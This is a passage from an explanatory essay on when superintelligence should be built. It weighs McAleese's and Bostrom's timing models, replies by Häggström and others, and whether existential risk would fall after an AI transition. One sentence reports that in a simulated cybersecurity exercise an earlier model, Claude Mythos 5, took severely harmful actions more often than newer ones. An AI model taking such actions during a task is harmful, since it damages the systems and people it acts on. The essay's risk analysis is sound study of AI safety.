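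McAleese prefers Bostrom's "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Slowing the most dangerous branches of biotechnology along with AI would allow more time for alignment work without making humanity face those other dangers first. It would also require more international coordination than anyone has yet achieved.

McAleese's figures of 50% and one percentage point a year are rough guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. With a 50% starting risk and research ten times slower, the left side of the waiting condition is 0.1% ÷ 0.5, or 0.2% a year, which is still about twice the combined non-AI risk. By McAleese's own test, humanity should speed up only if the other risks exceed about 1% a year, or 63% over a century, which is far above anything in Ord's table.

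It is less certain that the AI risk would fall at all. McAleese expects that there will be more researchers and that they will learn which designs matter, but also that they will use up the easy ideas first. A war could disrupt cooperation, and cheaper hardware could let many more groups build a superintelligence, including some without safety teams. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5, which is some evidence of progress. But nobody knows how to convert that improvement into a change in the chance of an existential catastrophe.

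The background risk could also change. AI systems short of superintelligence may make engineered pandemics more likely, and a pause at the wrong moment would prolong that exposure. If *r* were ten times as high as Ord's average, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the AI risk from 10% to below 1.4%. On the other hand, better defences could lower *r* and make waiting less dangerous. If *r* stays at 0.091% a year, humanity's chance of survival halves about every 760 years, so almost any gamble on superintelligence eventually looks better than never building it. This is one of the model's odder conclusions, and it doesn't hold if people can keep reducing the other risks by ordinary means.

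A similar adjustment deals with the assumption that superintelligence would remove everything. If it would leave a continuing yearly risk of $r_1$, waiting pays while

$$\frac{-a'(T)}{1 - a(T)} > r - r_1$$

If a safe superintelligence removed only half of the other risks, a ten-year delay would add about 0.45 percentage points of existential risk instead of 0.9. If it created more continuing risk than it removed, waiting would reduce total risk even without any progress on safety.

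### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

So far the aim has been to maximise humanity's chance of survival. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead asks when superintelligence should arrive if the aim is to give people already alive the longest and best lives possible. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could develop treatments for disease and ageing that would save most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

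His simplest model has only two options, which are to build superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everybody would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

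$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%.

In the more useful model, people can wait while safety improves. Its formula for the best launch date is almost the same as the survival model's. The main difference is that *r* becomes the yearly chance that an average person dies, which Bostrom sets at 2.5%. That is about 27 times the yearly non-AI existential risk implied by Ord's figures, so waiting looks far more harmful. The table compares Bostrom's results with those from the survival model, using Ord's figures for the other threats.

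| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for existing people, from 20% risk | Best wait for humanity's survival, from 20% risk | Best wait for existing people, from 50% risk | Best wait for humanity's survival, from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 87 years | None | 178 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 30 years | 9.4 years | 39 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years | 3.9 years | 9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

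The reductions in risk are proportional, so a 10% annual reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18% after one year. The two aims imply similar timing if safety improves very quickly. If it improves slowly, somebody who cares only about existing people should want superintelligence soon, because most of them would die before the research reduced the risk much, while somebody who cares about humanity's survival should wait for decades.

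Bostrom then adds complications to the basic model, in which the best wait is eight months for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it falls to zero. It rises again to about 13 months if each additional year of life matters a little less than the one before. These changes are fairly small, but with a 50% risk that falls by only a hundredth each year, the best wait varies between zero and 29 years.

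The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, and someone living in misery has less to lose if an early launch goes wrong. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore generally favour an earlier launch. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would favour a later one, since most people could then survive the wait.

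In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress over the following weeks or months, then diminishing returns. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

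This assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will be able and willing to stop. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, but he notes that any lead is now a few months at most. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or to the military, hardware might keep improving so that AI advanced explosively afterwards, or a temporary pause might become permanent. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

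*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that people who wanted to live as long as possible might accept a great deal of existential risk to get superintelligence, but it doesn't show that building superintelligence soon would reduce that risk. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the best timing for minimising existential risk as well, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

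### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then, if anybody objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did tell readers online that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible one.

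Working out what a moral view implies is ordinary philosophy, and Bostrom states his assumption in the paper's subtitle. But Häggström's criticism of the presentation is fair, because Bostrom writes in the abstract, without qualification, that developing superintelligence is "not like playing Russian roulette". Surgery that goes wrong kills one patient, who has usually agreed to it, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong could kill everyone, including people who had refused, and prevent all future generations from existing.

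Häggström's objection about consent is stronger, because it applies even if only existing people matter. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a risk, and the paper doesn't discuss consent. He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes they want. He expects they would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Many people care about their grandchildren's grandchildren, or about humanity continuing, and a calculation based on their own life expectancy leaves this out.

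One reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. So Bostrom's case for haste depends on people caring almost nothing about future generations.

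The same reader objected to the use of averages. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore pass his simplest test, since the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost anybody would call such a launch monstrous. Bostrom replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, ignores how the years are distributed, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable.

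Who gets the treatments matters in less gruesome cases too. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got them. The average person's life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. Others complained that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that if people could become safe individually and collectively by other means, his approach would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

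### Whether the danger would pass

Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Including them makes reducing existential risk enormously valuable only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad argues that if every later century is as dangerous as this one is now, making this century perfectly safe adds only one century to humanity's expected future. The next table starts from Ord's total of 1 in 6 and shows how much the benefit depends on the risk in later centuries.

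| How long the risk stays at 1 in 6 | Risk per century afterwards | Centuries gained by making this one safe |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | 1 in 6 | 1 |
| This century only | 1 in 100 | 17 |
| This century only | 1 in 10,000 | 1,667 |
| 10 centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 324 |
| 50 centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 |

Someone who thinks the future is extremely valuable and the present extremely dangerous needs a reason to expect the danger to end fairly soon. Economic growth is one possible reason. Bostrom cites an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people can already make technologies that could destroy them but can't yet afford to spend much on safety. Faster growth might shorten this period, even if it made the next few decades more dangerous.

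Superintelligence is the other obvious candidate for ending the other risks, and it would work faster. AI is a transition risk, which humanity might face only once, but removing it adds much to humanity's expected future only if the other risks also fall. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk this century and none later, while the other threats together carry an 8.7% risk every century. Removing the AI risk then adds only about one century to humanity's expected future, because another threat would probably end humanity before long. If surviving the transition also reduces the combined risk from the other threats to 1 in 10,000 per century from then on, removing the AI risk adds about 900 centuries.

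Someone who gave this reply only a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise expected the other risks to stay at 8.7%, should still expect to gain about 92 centuries. The reply would also raise the value of any work that helps humanity survive until a safe superintelligence arrives, including an asteroid search.

An existential risk of 1 in 10,000 per century means surviving about a million years on average. Any protection from superintelligence would have to keep working through political upheavals, new inventions and conflicts that nobody can foresee. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's work on lock-in suggests that AI could make institutions stable for that long. But a bad regime would then be just as hard to remove, so people who relied on such institutions for safety would need to give them the right goals at the start.
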